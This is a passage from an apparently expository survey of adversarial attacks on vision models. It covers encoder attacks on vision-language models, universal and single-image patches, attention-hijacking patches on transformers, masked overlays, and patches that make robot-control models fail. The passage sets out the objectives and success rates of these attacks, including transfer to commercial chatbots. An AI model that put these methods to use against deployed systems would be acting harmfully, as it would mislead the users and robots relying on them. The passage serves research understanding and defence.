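The second row is from RobustBench's table for CIFAR-100, which has photographs of the same size in 100 classes. The third is from the project's page on PyPI, an index of Python software.

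Defenses have improved considerably on CIFAR-10. The network that Madry and colleagues published in 2018, an early success for adversarial training, has a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The current leader, trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, is only about one percentage point less accurate than the undefended network when there is no attack. Still, an attacker can change its answer on about 21% of the images it would otherwise get right. CIFAR-10 also contains only tiny photographs in ten classes. With 100 classes, attacks defeat even the best model on more than half the test set.

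These scores are upper limits, since a better attack can only lower them. The second-placed CIFAR-10 model scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but other attacks lowered its score to 73.10%. The sixteenth-placed model fell from 71.28% to 64.20%.

The leaderboard may also be out of date. The CIFAR-10 table has no entries from after 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* reports record robust accuracy on ImageNet from training very large models on web-scale data, but its model doesn't lead the ImageNet table. So the best published classifiers may be more robust than these figures suggest.

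### Vision-language models

A vision-language model's vision encoder turns an image into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarises the image's content. A projection module converts the embedding into a form the language model can use alongside the user's text. Earlier white-box attacks computed gradients through the whole model. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) attacked only the encoder, which holds 1.6% to 18% of the parameters in the four open models they tested.

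The targeted attack adjusted an image until its embedding was close to that of a chosen second image, using the average squared difference between the embeddings as the loss. In one example, Granite-Vision described a picture of a military tank as an ambulance. The untargeted attack pushed the image's embedding as far as possible from where it started. It had to add a tiny amount of random noise first, because otherwise the two embeddings would be identical and the gradient of the distance between them would be zero.

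On Qwen2.5-VL, the encoder attack took about 100 seconds per image, while an attack through the full model ran for more than 20 minutes without success.

The test used 1,000 randomly paired ImageNet photographs, with 50 steps per attack. Each model described the altered image in a sentence, and a separate language model judged whether that sentence matched the target (for targeted attacks) or differed from the original description (for untargeted ones). A budget of 0.05 is about 13/255.

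| Model | Targeted, ε = 0.05 | Targeted, ε = 0.20 | Untargeted, ε = 0.05 | Untargeted, ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% | 97.5% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% | 97.1% |

Making these models give a wrong description is much easier than making them give a chosen one, although random pairing made the targeted task hard. The untargeted rates may be somewhat inflated, because two accurate descriptions of one photograph can mention different things, and Zini and colleagues don't report how often the judge calls two descriptions different when the image contains only random noise.

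The paper's description of Phi-3.5-Vision as highly robust to targeted attacks may be too generous. The attack's success rate on Phi stayed at about 2% even when the budget quadrupled, which suggests that the search failed to find good perturbations. A different attack might do better, especially since the untargeted version moved the same model's embeddings far enough to succeed 93% of the time.

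Many applications build on the same few encoders, so one perturbation may affect several of them. Pulfer and colleagues attacked one such encoder, DINOv2, without targeting any particular task. In their example, an altered photograph of a horse fooled both a classifier and a system for outlining objects. A perturbation aimed only at the outlining system did not change the classifier's label, "horse".

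### Models the attacker cannot inspect

Zini and colleagues argue that an attacker could prepare images on an open model and use them against any system with the same encoder. They didn't test this, and they leave transfer between different architectures to future work.

Fang, Fang and Wang (2026), in *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, tested transfer to commercial models. Their universal perturbation repeats a small texture across the image, which is meant to make the perturbation less dependent on any one picture. They combine it with a perturbation of the text prompt. The attack estimates gradients by adding random noise to the input and querying the model to measure how the loss changes. Its usual aim is to make the model answer "I am sorry" whatever the user asks.

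The attacks were built on LLaVA, an open model, and tested on three closed ones. They were compared with plain PGD and CroPA, an earlier attack designed to work across different prompts.

| Attack built on LLaVA | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.3% | 0.6% | 2.4% |
| CroPA | 2.0% | 1.1% | 8.5% |
| Texture and text perturbations | 41.3% | 37.9% | 49.6% |

Plain PGD almost never transferred. It follows the gradient of one network, and the same pixel changes may not help against another. The combined attack succeeded far more often, but the texture doesn't account for all of the improvement. In a separate test on LLaVA, Fang and colleagues scored how similar the answers were to the target sentence. Unaltered inputs scored 0.424, the image perturbation alone 0.693, the text perturbation alone 0.681, and both together 0.872. The text perturbation changes the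 model's internal representation of the prompt. Commercial chatbots accept only ordinary text, and the paper doesn't explain how the perturbation was applied to them.

The paper also gives the image budget inconsistently, as 8/255 in one place and 16/255 in another. In its main results, for three of the four open models on one dataset, the new attack beats one rival by exactly 0.050 and another by exactly 0.080 on each of four tasks. Independent measurements would rarely be this regular, so the high transfer rates need replication. The near-zero rates for PGD come from the same paper, but weak transfer is at least consistent with what Szegedy and colleagues found between much simpler networks in 2013.

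## What can replacing one region do?

A patch attack limits which pixels the attacker can change, but not how much the attacker can change them. Attackers search for effective patch content much as they search for faint noise. Lovisotto and colleagues build patches with PGD, and note that letting each pixel value range from 0 to 1 is the same as giving it a budget of 0.5 around mid-grey.

### Training one patch for any scene

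Brown and colleagues describe pasting as a function, A(p, x, l, t), where p is the patch, x the host image, l a location and t a transformation such as a rotation or a change of size. The function transforms the patch, then writes it over the image at l. For example, pasting the patch (0, 1) at the third pixel of the earlier row, (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9), gives (0.2, 0.5, 0, 1). Turning the patch around and pasting it at the first pixel of the original row gives (1, 0, 0.5, 0.9). At double size, the patch covers the whole row, which becomes (0, 0, 1, 1).

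The attacker looks for the patch that maximises

the average of log P(target class | A(p, x, l, t)) over random x, l and t.

Each training step pastes the patch onto random photographs, each time at a random position, size and rotation. It then traces the gradient at the pasted pixels back to the patch pixels they came from. Researchers call this expectation over transformation.

Averaging the logarithm of the target class's probability favors patches that work consistently across photographs. Suppose one patch gives the target class a probability of 0.99 on half the photographs and 0.01 on the rest, while another gives it 0.5 on all of them. Both average 0.5, but the average logarithm is −2.31 for the first patch and −0.69 for the second, so the second scores higher in training.

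Averaging also makes the patch work on unfamiliar backgrounds. Content that depends on a particular photograph helps on a few training images and does nothing or hurts on the others, so training leaves mostly content that raises the target's score in almost any surroundings. The same applies to position, size and rotation, which change when someone prints the patch and photographs it from a new spot. A patch trained this way doesn't have to line up with the host pixel by pixel, as faint noise does. Its large contrasts also survive a printer's colour errors better than a change of 8/255 would.

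Brown and colleagues tested patches designed to make ImageNet classifiers output "toaster" on five networks. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places on 400 photographs. In the white-box tests, they trained the patches on the networks under attack. In the black-box test, they trained on four networks and attacked the fifth. A photograph of a real toaster, pasted in as a control, was far less effective than the trained patches. Karmon and colleagues report that a white-box patch had to cover about 10% of the image, or a 71 by 71 pixel square in a 224 by 224 image, to succeed about 90% of the time.

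The patch also worked when printed as a sticker. The classifier VGG16 labelled a photograph of a table "banana" with 97% confidence, and when the sticker was placed on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The patch also worked on a phone app that Brown and colleagues had no access to, but only when it took up a large part of the picture. One reason may be that they hadn't trained the patch to allow for the colours a printer can reproduce.

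### Fitting a patch to one photograph

A patch can be much smaller if it only has to work in one position on one image. In LaVAN, Karmon and colleagues fitted a 42 by 42 pixel square to a single 299 by 299 photograph, covering about 2% of its area. They placed the square near a corner, where it was unlikely to cover the main object. They then adjusted it to raise the score of a chosen class and lower the score of the current top class, stopping when the network, Inception v3, gave the chosen class a probability of at least 90% or after 10,000 steps.

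The single-image experiment used the network domain, where patch values can go outside the 0 to 1 range of real pictures, so the patch exists only as numbers fed straight into the network. In the image domain, patch values stay within that range.

Karmon and colleagues also trained 28 patches that weren't tied to one photograph, for 14 target classes in both domains. They trained each patch on a random photograph and position at each step, then pasted it into the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs.

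| Patch | Target class with at least 90% confidence | Target class in first place | Original class no longer in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph and place, network domain | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Any photograph, network domain | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Any photograph, image domain | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

Only the image-domain figures describe something an attacker could put in an image file. The single-image figures are also slightly uncertain, because the paper reports 100 attempts in one place and 110 in another.

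Shifting a single-image patch by one pixel brought back the original label with high confidence. Patches trained over many positions were much less sensitive to location. In the network domain, they put the target class above 90% confidence at an average of 83% of the positions tested. That is nearly twice the rate in the bottom right corner, so a corner may be a poor place for a patch on this network.

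Results also varied with the target class. On photographs of bananas, the image-domain "baseball" patch gave its target an average probability of 0.98, and the "volcano" patch only 0.06. Karmon and colleagues suggest that a class recognisable from its local texture fits in a small square more easily than one recognisable from its overall shape, though they tested too few classes to be sure.

Brown and colleagues' 10% patch had to work at random sizes and rotations, while LaVAN's patches had a fixed size and orientation. The two papers therefore don't establish that LaVAN's method is five times as efficient.

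The papers also disagree about why patches work. Brown and colleagues believe that a classifier, which must give one label to a scene containing many objects, learns to label the most salient object, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by computing which pixels would have to change to restore the correct label. If the patch were the most salient thing in the image, those changes should have been concentrated in the patch. But the square that needed the most change overlapped the patch in at most 5.4% of cases.

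This is weaker evidence against the salience explanation than it looks. A gradient measures the effect of a small further change, and once a patch has pushed the network far towards the wrong answer, small changes to the patch may have little effect. Deleting the patch would test its influence more directly.

### Why convolutional networks give way

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 averages its local features, so a few extreme ones can determine the prediction. If nine features favour "dog" over "cat" by 2 points each and a tenth, under the patch, favours "cat" by 30, the average favours "cat" by 1.2 points. Xiang and colleagues found a similar imbalance on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. With a patch over 3% of the pixels, 43.6% of ResNet-50's local features still pointed to the correct class, but the network misclassified 99.1% of the images.

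*DetectorGuard* (2021), a paper on defending object detectors, gives a formula for how many features a patch can reach. Along each side of the image, the limit is

(p + r − 1)/s, rounded up,

where p is the width of the patch, r the width of the area that each feature depends on (its receptive field) and s the distance between neighbouring receptive fields. Take a 50-pixel patch and a network whose receptive fields are 17 pixels wide and 8 apart. The formula gives 9 features in each direction, or 81 in total, about a tenth of the 784 needed to cover a 224 by 224 image at that spacing. For ResNet-50, with receptive fields 483 pixels wide and 32 apart, it gives 17 in each direction. The network has only 7, so the patch can reach all of them.

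### Limits on area and number of regions

A patch attack can change each pixel by any amount, so researchers limit the patch's area and sometimes the number of separate pieces. The CIKM 2020 AnalytiCup, a contest in fooling object detectors, limited both. According to *Fooling Object Detectors* (Zhang, Wang and Ruan, 2020), contestants could change at most 2% of an image's pixels, by any amount, in at most ten connected regions. Pixels belonged to the same region if they touched along a side or at a corner. In a 500 by 500 image, 2% is 5,000 pixels, enough for one 70 by 70 square or ten 22 by 22 squares. Without the limit on regions, an attacker could scatter 5,000 single pixels across the image.

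Zhang and colleagues used the detectors' gradients to choose where to put the patches. They mapped how strongly the detectors responded to each pixel, averaged over several noisy copies of the image, and selected the pixels with the strongest responses. They then kept a pixel only if half its neighbours were also selected, and raised the threshold until the selection met both limits. In their examples, the selected regions fell on places such as a horse's eye and a skateboard. They used PGD to fill these regions with content that made two detectors, YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN, miss objects.

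The entry came 17th. After reviewing other leading entries, Zhang and colleagues concluded that thin lines did more damage than blocks with fewer pixels, and that location mattered less. They suspect that a line works better because it crosses more of the areas that the network's filters examine. They didn't test this, but the formula in *DetectorGuard* is consistent with their explanation. With receptive fields 17 pixels wide and 8 apart, a 20 by 20 block reaches up to 25 features, while a line 2 pixels wide and 200 long has the same area and reaches up to 81. But each receptive field contains less of the line than it would of the block, so reaching more features doesn't guarantee a stronger attack.

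An attacker can also penalise a patch's area instead of setting a fixed limit on it. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) describes a universal patch against CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text, and optimises the patch's mask as well as its content. One penalty, on the sum of the mask's values, favours a small patch but doesn't guarantee any particular size. Another, on differences between neighbouring pixels, discourages scattered specks. The mask's values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the patch may be partly transparent.

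### Why transformers give way

A vision transformer cuts the image into squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. From each token, the network computes a query, a key and a value. It scores every query against every key, converts each query's scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to average the values.

The conversion from scores to attention is exponential, so a single square can take nearly all the attention. A 224 by 224 image has 196 squares. If all the scores for a query are equal, each square gets about 0.5% of the attention. If one square scores 5 points more than the rest, it gets 43%, and with a lead of 10 points it gets 99%.

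Lovisotto and colleagues explain how a patch can do this to most queries at once. In trained transformers, the queries tend to lie close together, and so do the keys, but the two groups are far apart. If the attacker moves the patch's key towards the queries, that key becomes the best match for almost all of them. Ordinary PGD largely fails to do this, because the gradient through the attention weights is typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. Lovisotto and colleagues therefore added a term to the attacker's objective that directly rewards a high score between the patch's key and the queries.

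In one experiment, researchers put a 16 by 16 pixel patch in the top left corner of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The patch covers 0.5% of a 224 by 224 image and 0.17% of a 384 by 384 one. ViT and DeiT are transformers with the same basic design but different training.

| Network | Accuracy without a patch | With a PGD patch | With the attention term added |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6% | 49.0% | – |
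| ViT-B, 224 pixels | 85.0% | 3.1% | 0.1% |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4% | 13.2% | 1.9% |
| DeiT-B, 224 pixels | 82.0% | 16.8% | 13.1% |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0% | 41.7% | 40.6% |

On larger images, the attention term helped the attack a lot against ViT but hardly at all against DeiT, whose accuracy stayed close to ResNet-50's. Robustness evidently depends on training as well as architecture.

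In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) made the comparison fairer by training ResNet-50 and a transformer of similar size, DeiT-small, in exactly the same way and attacking only photographs that both classified correctly. One 16 by 16 pixel patch fooled DeiT-small 61.5% of the time and ResNet-50 30.6%. With four patches, or about 2% of the image, the rates were 100% and 87.2%.

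A patch's position matters more for convolutional networks than for vision transformers. Gu and colleagues found that patches near the centre were the most effective against ResNet-18, while a small DeiT was about equally vulnerable everywhere. Lovisotto and colleagues put their patch in a corner, which therefore probably made ResNet-50 look more robust than it is.

The transformers did better against ordinary damage. When Gu and colleagues applied blur, noise and similar corruptions to 96 of the 196 squares, DeiT-small made mistakes on 7.4% of photographs and ResNet-50 on 18.2%. Attention maps suggest that the transformer gives damaged squares less weight, which helps unless an attacker designs a square to attract attention.

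Gu and colleagues also repeated LaVAN's gradient measurements. A 16 by 16 patch, which covers 0.51% of the image, accounted for 0.42% to 0.55% of the total gradient in ResNet-50, roughly its share of the area, but about 2% in DeiT-small, four times its share. Brown and colleagues' idea that patches work by being salient therefore fits transformers better than it fits convolutional networks.

A patch can make DETR, the transformer-based object detector, miss objects elsewhere in the image. Brown and colleagues had also predicted a smaller effect on detectors, in which the detector would find a toaster where the patch was and handle the rest of the image normally. Lovisotto and colleagues trained patches to make DETR miss objects, and they left objects that mostly overlapped the patch out of the scoring. With a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image, the mean average precision of one version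 of DETR fell from 54.4 to 2.1. It fell only to 31.8 when the patch was trained without the attention term.

### Vision-language models that return only text

Most patch attacks need gradients or at least scores, but a commercial chatbot usually returns only text. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HardPatch, an attack for this case. It divides the image into 49 cells and blacks out each one in turn, using a separate text encoder to measure how much the answer changes. It then fills the most sensitive cell with random noise, tries small random variations, and moves towards those that bring the answer closer to the target text. If that isn't enough, it adds the next most sensitive cell, up to a total of four, or about 8% of the image.

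The results below are for LLaVA-1.5 on photographs from the standard MS-COCO dataset, with "Unknown" as the target answer. The scores measure how similar the model's answers are to "Unknown" on a classification task.

| Image | Similarity to the target answer |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.385 |
| One cell replaced | 0.626 |
| Two cells | 0.757 |
| Three cells | 0.861 |
| Four cells | 0.875 |
| Four cells, in random order of sensitivity | 0.729 |

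Choosing the right cells helps, and so does the pattern placed in them. Blacking out cells without adding a pattern gave an average similarity of only 0.463 over three tasks, against 0.865 for the full attack. So the attack does more than cover up information the model uses.

Without gradients, a patch should also be easier to search for than full-image noise, because a patch of four cells in a 224 by 224 image has only 12,288 values, while the whole image has 150,528. Ai and colleagues report that noise with a budget of 16/255 took about twice as many queries as the patch and gave worse results.

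But these similarity scores aren't success rates, because the paper counts a targeted attack as successful only if the answer exactly matches the target, and it doesn't report how often that happened in these tests. The search also stops once similarity exceeds 0.8, which helps explain why most scores are slightly above that. On GPT-4V and Claude 3.5, two commercial models that are now several generations old, the scores were 0.759 and 0.772.

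Ai and colleagues describe replacing cells with noise, but they also state a budget of 16/255 without explaining what they measure it from. If they measure it from the host image, the attack is a masked overlay and not a patch replacement. They also say that an attack takes 100 to 300 queries, which is hard to reconcile with their settings of 100 steps with 200 variations each, or 20,000 queries for a single cell. The claim that the attack is cheap enough to use against a paid service needs independent confirmation.

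### Models that steer robots

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) attacked three of these models with a 50 by 50 pixel patch, which covers about 5% of the 224 by 224 camera image. The attack needs only the model's encoders, which turn the image and the instruction into embeddings, whereas earlier attacks needed all of the model's weights.

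The objective has two parts. One pushes the embedding of each piece of the image away from its value without the patch. The other changes how closely the image embeddings match those of the words in the instruction. The attack relies on these distorted embeddings to make the robot fail, and doesn't specify a wrong movement.

Xu and colleagues tested the patches in LIBERO, a robot simulator, on four groups of ten tasks, with 50 attempts per task. The table gives failure rates averaged over the four groups. The noise patch is a square of random pixels. For the last column, they trained the patch on the publicly available base model and used it against the version adapted to the tasks.

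| Model | No patch | Noise patch | Trained patch | Patch trained on base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.3% | 46.7% | 100% | 75.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 2.8% | 14.3% | 64.8% | 29.8% |
| π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% | 23.9% |

OpenVLA failed every time with the trained patch in view. But even random pixels nearly doubled its failure rate, so part of the harm comes from putting any strange object in front of the camera. For π0, a patch trained on its base model raised failures only 4.5 percentage points above the rate for random noise, which suggests that an attacker without the exact encoder could do little to this model.

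Attention maps for OpenVLA resemble the results for image classifiers. With the trained patch in the corner, attention from the instruction's words went mostly to the patch and much less to the robot arm and the objects. Random noise in the same place barely changed where attention went. The trained patches also looked somewhat like robot arms. Xu and colleagues suspect that the encoders rely too heavily on the arm's appearance, since an arm is visible in nearly every training image.

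OpenVLA-OFT and π0 have a second camera on the robot's wrist, and the extra view may explain part of their resistance. The models also differ in other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the cameras' effect. It also used a separate patch for each camera, whereas a real sticker would appear in both views at different sizes and angles. The study didn't test a printed patch on a physical robot.

As a defence, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned OpenVLA's image encoder to produce nearly the same embedding with a patch as without one, while keeping its embeddings of clean images close to the originals. They kept generating new patches during training so that the encoder wouldn't adapt to just one. The failure rate fell from 100% to 65.8% with trained patches and from 46.7% to 27.2% with noise patches. Without a patch, it rose slightly, from 25.3% to 26.8%. After fine-tuning, noise patches therefore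 caused almost no extra failures, and trained patches caused about half as many as before. Xu and colleagues don't say whether they made new patches against the fine-tuned encoder, which would be a harder test.

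## What can adding to or tinting one region do?

A masked additive overlay, x + m⊙δ, limits where and how much the image can change, as in the malicious image patches that Aichberger and colleagues added to screenshots. An attacker can recover some of the strength lost to these limits by choosing a region where the model is more sensitive or by using a larger perturbation budget.

### Keeping a gradient attack inside the region

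To confine projected gradient descent (PGD) to a region, the attacker multiplies by the mask at every step. In its simplest form, the update that Hu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *XSPA*, use is

δₖ₊₁ = m⊙clip(δₖ + η·sign(∇L), −ε, ε),

where η is the step size and the mask sets every change outside the region to zero.

Take the earlier row of four pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9), with the last two as the region, a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.04. If the gradient's signs are +, −, − and +, the first step gives (0.2, 0.5, 0.46, 0.94). If the signs stay the same, the third step reaches the limit at (0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 1.0). The first two pixels don't change, but they still affect the gradient because the network processes the whole image.

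The attacker has to apply the mask during the search, not afterwards. In the earlier two-pixel example, changing the pixels by a and b raised the loss by a + 0.2b − 10ab, and PGD ended at a = 0.1 and b = −0.1. Suppose the attacker may change only the second pixel. Cropping the finished perturbation leaves b = −0.1, which lowers the loss by 0.02. If the attacker instead applies the mask at every step, a stays at zero, so PGD moves b to 0.1 and raises the loss by 0.02.

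### Choosing the region

An attacker can pick the region by hand, for example a square in the middle of the image. In *Visually Imperceptible Adversarial Patch Attacks on Digital Images*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2020) instead chose the region with Grad-CAM, which finds the parts of an image that a convolutional network relies on. The network's last convolutional layer produces a set of coarse grids, each recording where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how strongly it raises the score of the correct class, adds the grids together and sets negative values to zero. Qian and colleagues kept the pixels whose values in the result were above a threshold and gave the most important ones the largest mask values, so the attack changes those pixels most.

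To check that these regions matter, they blacked out parts of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Blacking out everything except the region lowered accuracy by at most 3%, while blacking out the region lowered it by at least 60%.

The masked attack then fooled ResNet-18 on 99.89% of CIFAR-10 images, against 93.18% for full-image PGD. This comparison probably overstates the masked attack's advantage, because PGD ran for only 20 steps, and RobustBench lists zero accuracy for an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier at half the perturbation budget PGD had here.

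Carlini and Wagner's attack is a better benchmark because it also tries to keep the changes small. On ImageNet photographs, it succeeded 99.33% of the time, with absolute changes totaling 299 on average. The masked attack succeeded 99.80% of the time with a total of 168, although its ℓ2 norm was higher (1.33 against 1.13). The paper's counts of altered pixels are hard to reconcile, so it is unclear how small the regions were.

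Targeting salient regions also seems to help an attack transfer to other classifiers. Changes that Qian and colleagues made for VGG-19 fooled ResNet-101 on 66.67% of photographs, compared with 54.52% for PGD and 30% for LaVAN's patches. They suspect that different classifiers rely on similar parts of an object.

Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Natural AE*, let the search adjust the mask and the perturbation together. Each mask value can lie anywhere from 0 to 1 and scales the change at its pixel. The search minimises

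a·‖m⊙δ‖ + b·‖m‖ + c·R(m⊙δ) − L,

where L is the object detector's loss and a, b and c are weights. The first term penalises large changes and the second penalises a large mask. R penalises colours that don't resemble the graffiti and stickers in photographs of real stop signs.

Xue and colleagues still chose the starting mask by hand, setting it to 1 on the red part of a stop sign and 0 on the white letters and border, where people would notice changes most easily. They printed three altered signs on A3 paper and photographed them from 45 positions, 1 to 5 metres away. The signs fooled the detectors they were made for, Faster R-CNN or YOLOv2, in 58% to 73% of indoor tests and 60% to 82% of outdoor ones. One sign with faint changes succeeded in only 57.78% of indoor tests, compared with 80% outdoors. Xue and colleagues attribute this to dim light, in which the camera could not record such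 small differences.

### How success falls as the region shrinks

In *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) compared three attacks confined to a central region of the image as they shrank that region. They attacked Inception v3 with 50 ImageNet photographs from nine classes. The budget was 0.05 for the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and 0.02 for PGD, while Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed budget.

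| Active area, as reported | FGSM | PGD | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 76% | 100% | 82% |
| 75% | 72% | 100% | 88% |
| 50% | 60% | 84% | 82% |
| 25% | 22% | 36% | 72% |

The FGSM column uses a different definition of success. Reddy and Gujral counted an FGSM attack as successful if it cut the network's confidence in its original answer by at least half, even if the answer stayed the same. PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks counted as successful only if they changed the answer within 250 steps.

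With only 50 photographs, each one accounts for two percentage points. The rise from 82% to 88% for Carlini–Wagner is a difference of three photographs and is probably noise, since a smaller region can't make the best possible attack stronger. The drops at the smallest size are too large to dismiss as noise, at least for FGSM and PGD.

The regions were probably smaller than the table suggests. FGSM moves nearly every permitted pixel by the full budget, so its average change over the whole image should be proportional to the region's area. That average fell by 43%, 74% and 94%, which implies that the regions covered about 57%, 26% and 6% of the image. These are close to the squares of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, so the reported percentages probably describe the region's width and height. If so, Carlini–Wagner still succeeded on 72% of the photographs when limited to about a sixteenth of the image.

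The iterative attacks made up for the smaller area by changing each pixel in it more. At the smallest size, PGD's average change over the whole image fell by 70%. Each altered pixel therefore changed about 19% more if the area fell by 75%, as reported, or almost five times as much if it fell by 94%. Carlini–Wagner has no per-pixel limit, which is probably why it held up best.

PGD's budget should have mostly prevented this. With steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.02, the gap between the largest increase and the largest decrease should at most double, but Reddy and Gujral report that it grew by 289%. Their code may not have enforced the budget, in which case 36% is too high for a true limit of 0.02. PGD also needed almost 24 times as many steps at the smallest size as on the full image.

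### A thin X across the image

Hu and colleagues confined their attack to an X made of two thin diagonal lines. The X covers about 1.76% of a 224 by 224 image, or roughly 880 pixels. Under the earlier equal-weights calculation for linear scores, even turning all those pixels black or white would have only as much effect as full-image noise with a budget of about 2/255.

The attack targets CLIP, which classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of short texts, one for each class. It moves the image's embedding away from the correct class and from descriptions of the original scene, and towards descriptions that the attacker chose. Another term in the attack's objective discourages abrupt changes along the lines. Removing this term lowered the success rate against one encoder from 70% to 55.67%, so smoothness helped the search find successful perturbations as well as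 improving their appearance.

On 300 photographs from MS-COCO, OpenCLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 97% to 30%, and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14's fell from 93% to 40.67%. The accuracy of two other encoders fell from 98% to about 60%. The success rates that Hu and colleagues report are 100% minus the accuracy, so they include photographs that the encoder got wrong before the attack.

Six vision-language models then captioned the altered images and answered questions about them. GPT-4 scored how well each caption matched the photograph and whether each answer was correct.

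| Model | Caption score, unaltered | Caption score, with X | Answer score, unaltered | Answer score, with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 | 46.4 | 68.0 | 47.5 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 | 44.2 | 64.0 | 48.9 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 | 11.6 | 45.0 | 14.3 |
| BLIP-2 (ViT-L) | 75.1 | 21.9 | 63.0 | 18.6 |
| BLIP-2 | 75.0 | 59.0 | 54.0 | 19.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.5 | 40.9 | 68.0 | 43.7 |

These models are old, and their image encoders belong to the same families as those in the classification test. The results are therefore little evidence about a model whose encoder the attacker doesn't know.

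The X may work so well because it touches so much of the image. Lines running from corner to corner would cross at least 28 of a vision transformer's 196 squares, while a solid 30 by 30 pixel block of about the same area can touch at most nine. But Hu and colleagues compared the X only with attacks that alter light and shadow, not with another shape of the same size, so the shape itself may not matter.

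Success against OpenCLIP rose from 23% to 70% as Hu and colleagues increased the budget. The changes are more visible than the paper's title claims. GPT-4o rated the naturalness of the unaltered photographs at 3.65 out of 4 and the altered ones at 2.71 to 2.89.

### Attacking one region after another

An attacker with access to the whole image can still benefit from working on one region at a time. *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Kwak, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents SAGA, an attack that uses an attention map to decide the order in which it changes regions. The map comes from an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and shows which parts of the image the model attends to when it writes a caption. In the paper's tests, changes to regions with more attention had a larger effect on the attacker's loss.

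Attention adds up to 100%, so when a region loses some, other regions must gain. If the attack affects only the scores inside that region, the others gain in proportion to what they already had. Suppose one region has 50% of the attention, a second has 20% and a third has 5%. If an attack cuts the first to 30%, the second should rise to 28% and the third to 7%. The second region is then the natural next target. Kwak and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between predicted and actual changes, so the rule is only a rough guide.

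SAGA uses the original map to plan 30 overlapping regions in ten stages, starting with the areas that get the most attention and gradually widening the search. It changes only the current region in each update and keeps every pixel within 16/255 of the host image. It aims to produce an image whose embedding matches that of a chosen text in three CLIP models.

Kwak and colleagues tested SAGA on 1,000 images and ten vision-language models that the attack had no access to. An attack counted as successful if another language model gave the resulting caption a similarity score above 0.5 with the target text. Two earlier methods, M-Attack and FOA-Attack, used the same budget and CLIP models but picked regions at random.

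| Closed model | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | SAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 35% | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 25% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 57% | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini | 35% | 36% | 42% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 44% | 45% | 59% |

On the five open models, SAGA succeeded between 25% and 67% of the time and outperformed both rival methods on each. These transfer rates are much higher than plain PGD's in Fang and colleagues' tests, which used older models.

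However, the finished perturbation extends beyond a small region. Kwak and colleagues report a normalised ℓ1 distance of 0.0269. If this is the average change per pixel value, at least 43% of the values must have changed, because none can change by more than 16/255, or 0.063. The results therefore support attacking one region at a time, but they don't show what an attacker could do with access to only one region.

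### Tinting a region

A blended overlay, (1 − αm)⊙x + αm⊙p, has no fixed budget. The largest possible change to a mid-grey pixel is half the opacity. A tint at 6.3% opacity can change mid-grey by at most 8/255, and one at 60% opacity by up to 0.3, or about 76/255.

Li and Ji trained a network to generate a patch's content and position for each photograph. The mask can take any value from 0 to 1, so the method can make both opaque patches and tints. On a face-recognition network, success rose with opacity. For patches covering 5% or 10% of the image, success was close to its maximum at an opacity of 0.6, so the attacker could leave 40% of the photograph's contrast under the patch with little loss of success.

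Choosing the position helped most when the patch was small. When the patch covered 1% of the pixels, the attack on the face-recognition network succeeded 46.3% of the time in positions the generator chose and 35.4% of the time in random ones. At 10%, the rates were 99.5% and 96.5%.

A visible watermark, such as a photo agency's faint logo across a picture, fits the same formula. The mask has the shape of the logo and p holds its colour. An attacker who must keep the logo recognisable can't choose the content freely, but may still be able to choose the logo's position, size and opacity.

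### Films on a camera lens

An attacker can also tint part of an image by sticking a film on the camera. Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, printed small dots on transparent film and placed it over the lens. The lens can't bring the dots into focus, so each one appears in the picture as a faint, blurry spot. They modelled a spot as a blended overlay whose opacity is

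α_max·exp(−d^β),

where d is the squared distance from the centre divided by the squared radius, and β controls how sharply the edge fades. With a maximum opacity of 0.3, a radius of 40 pixels and β = 1, the opacity is 0.3 at the centre, 0.11 at 40 pixels and about 0.005 at 80.

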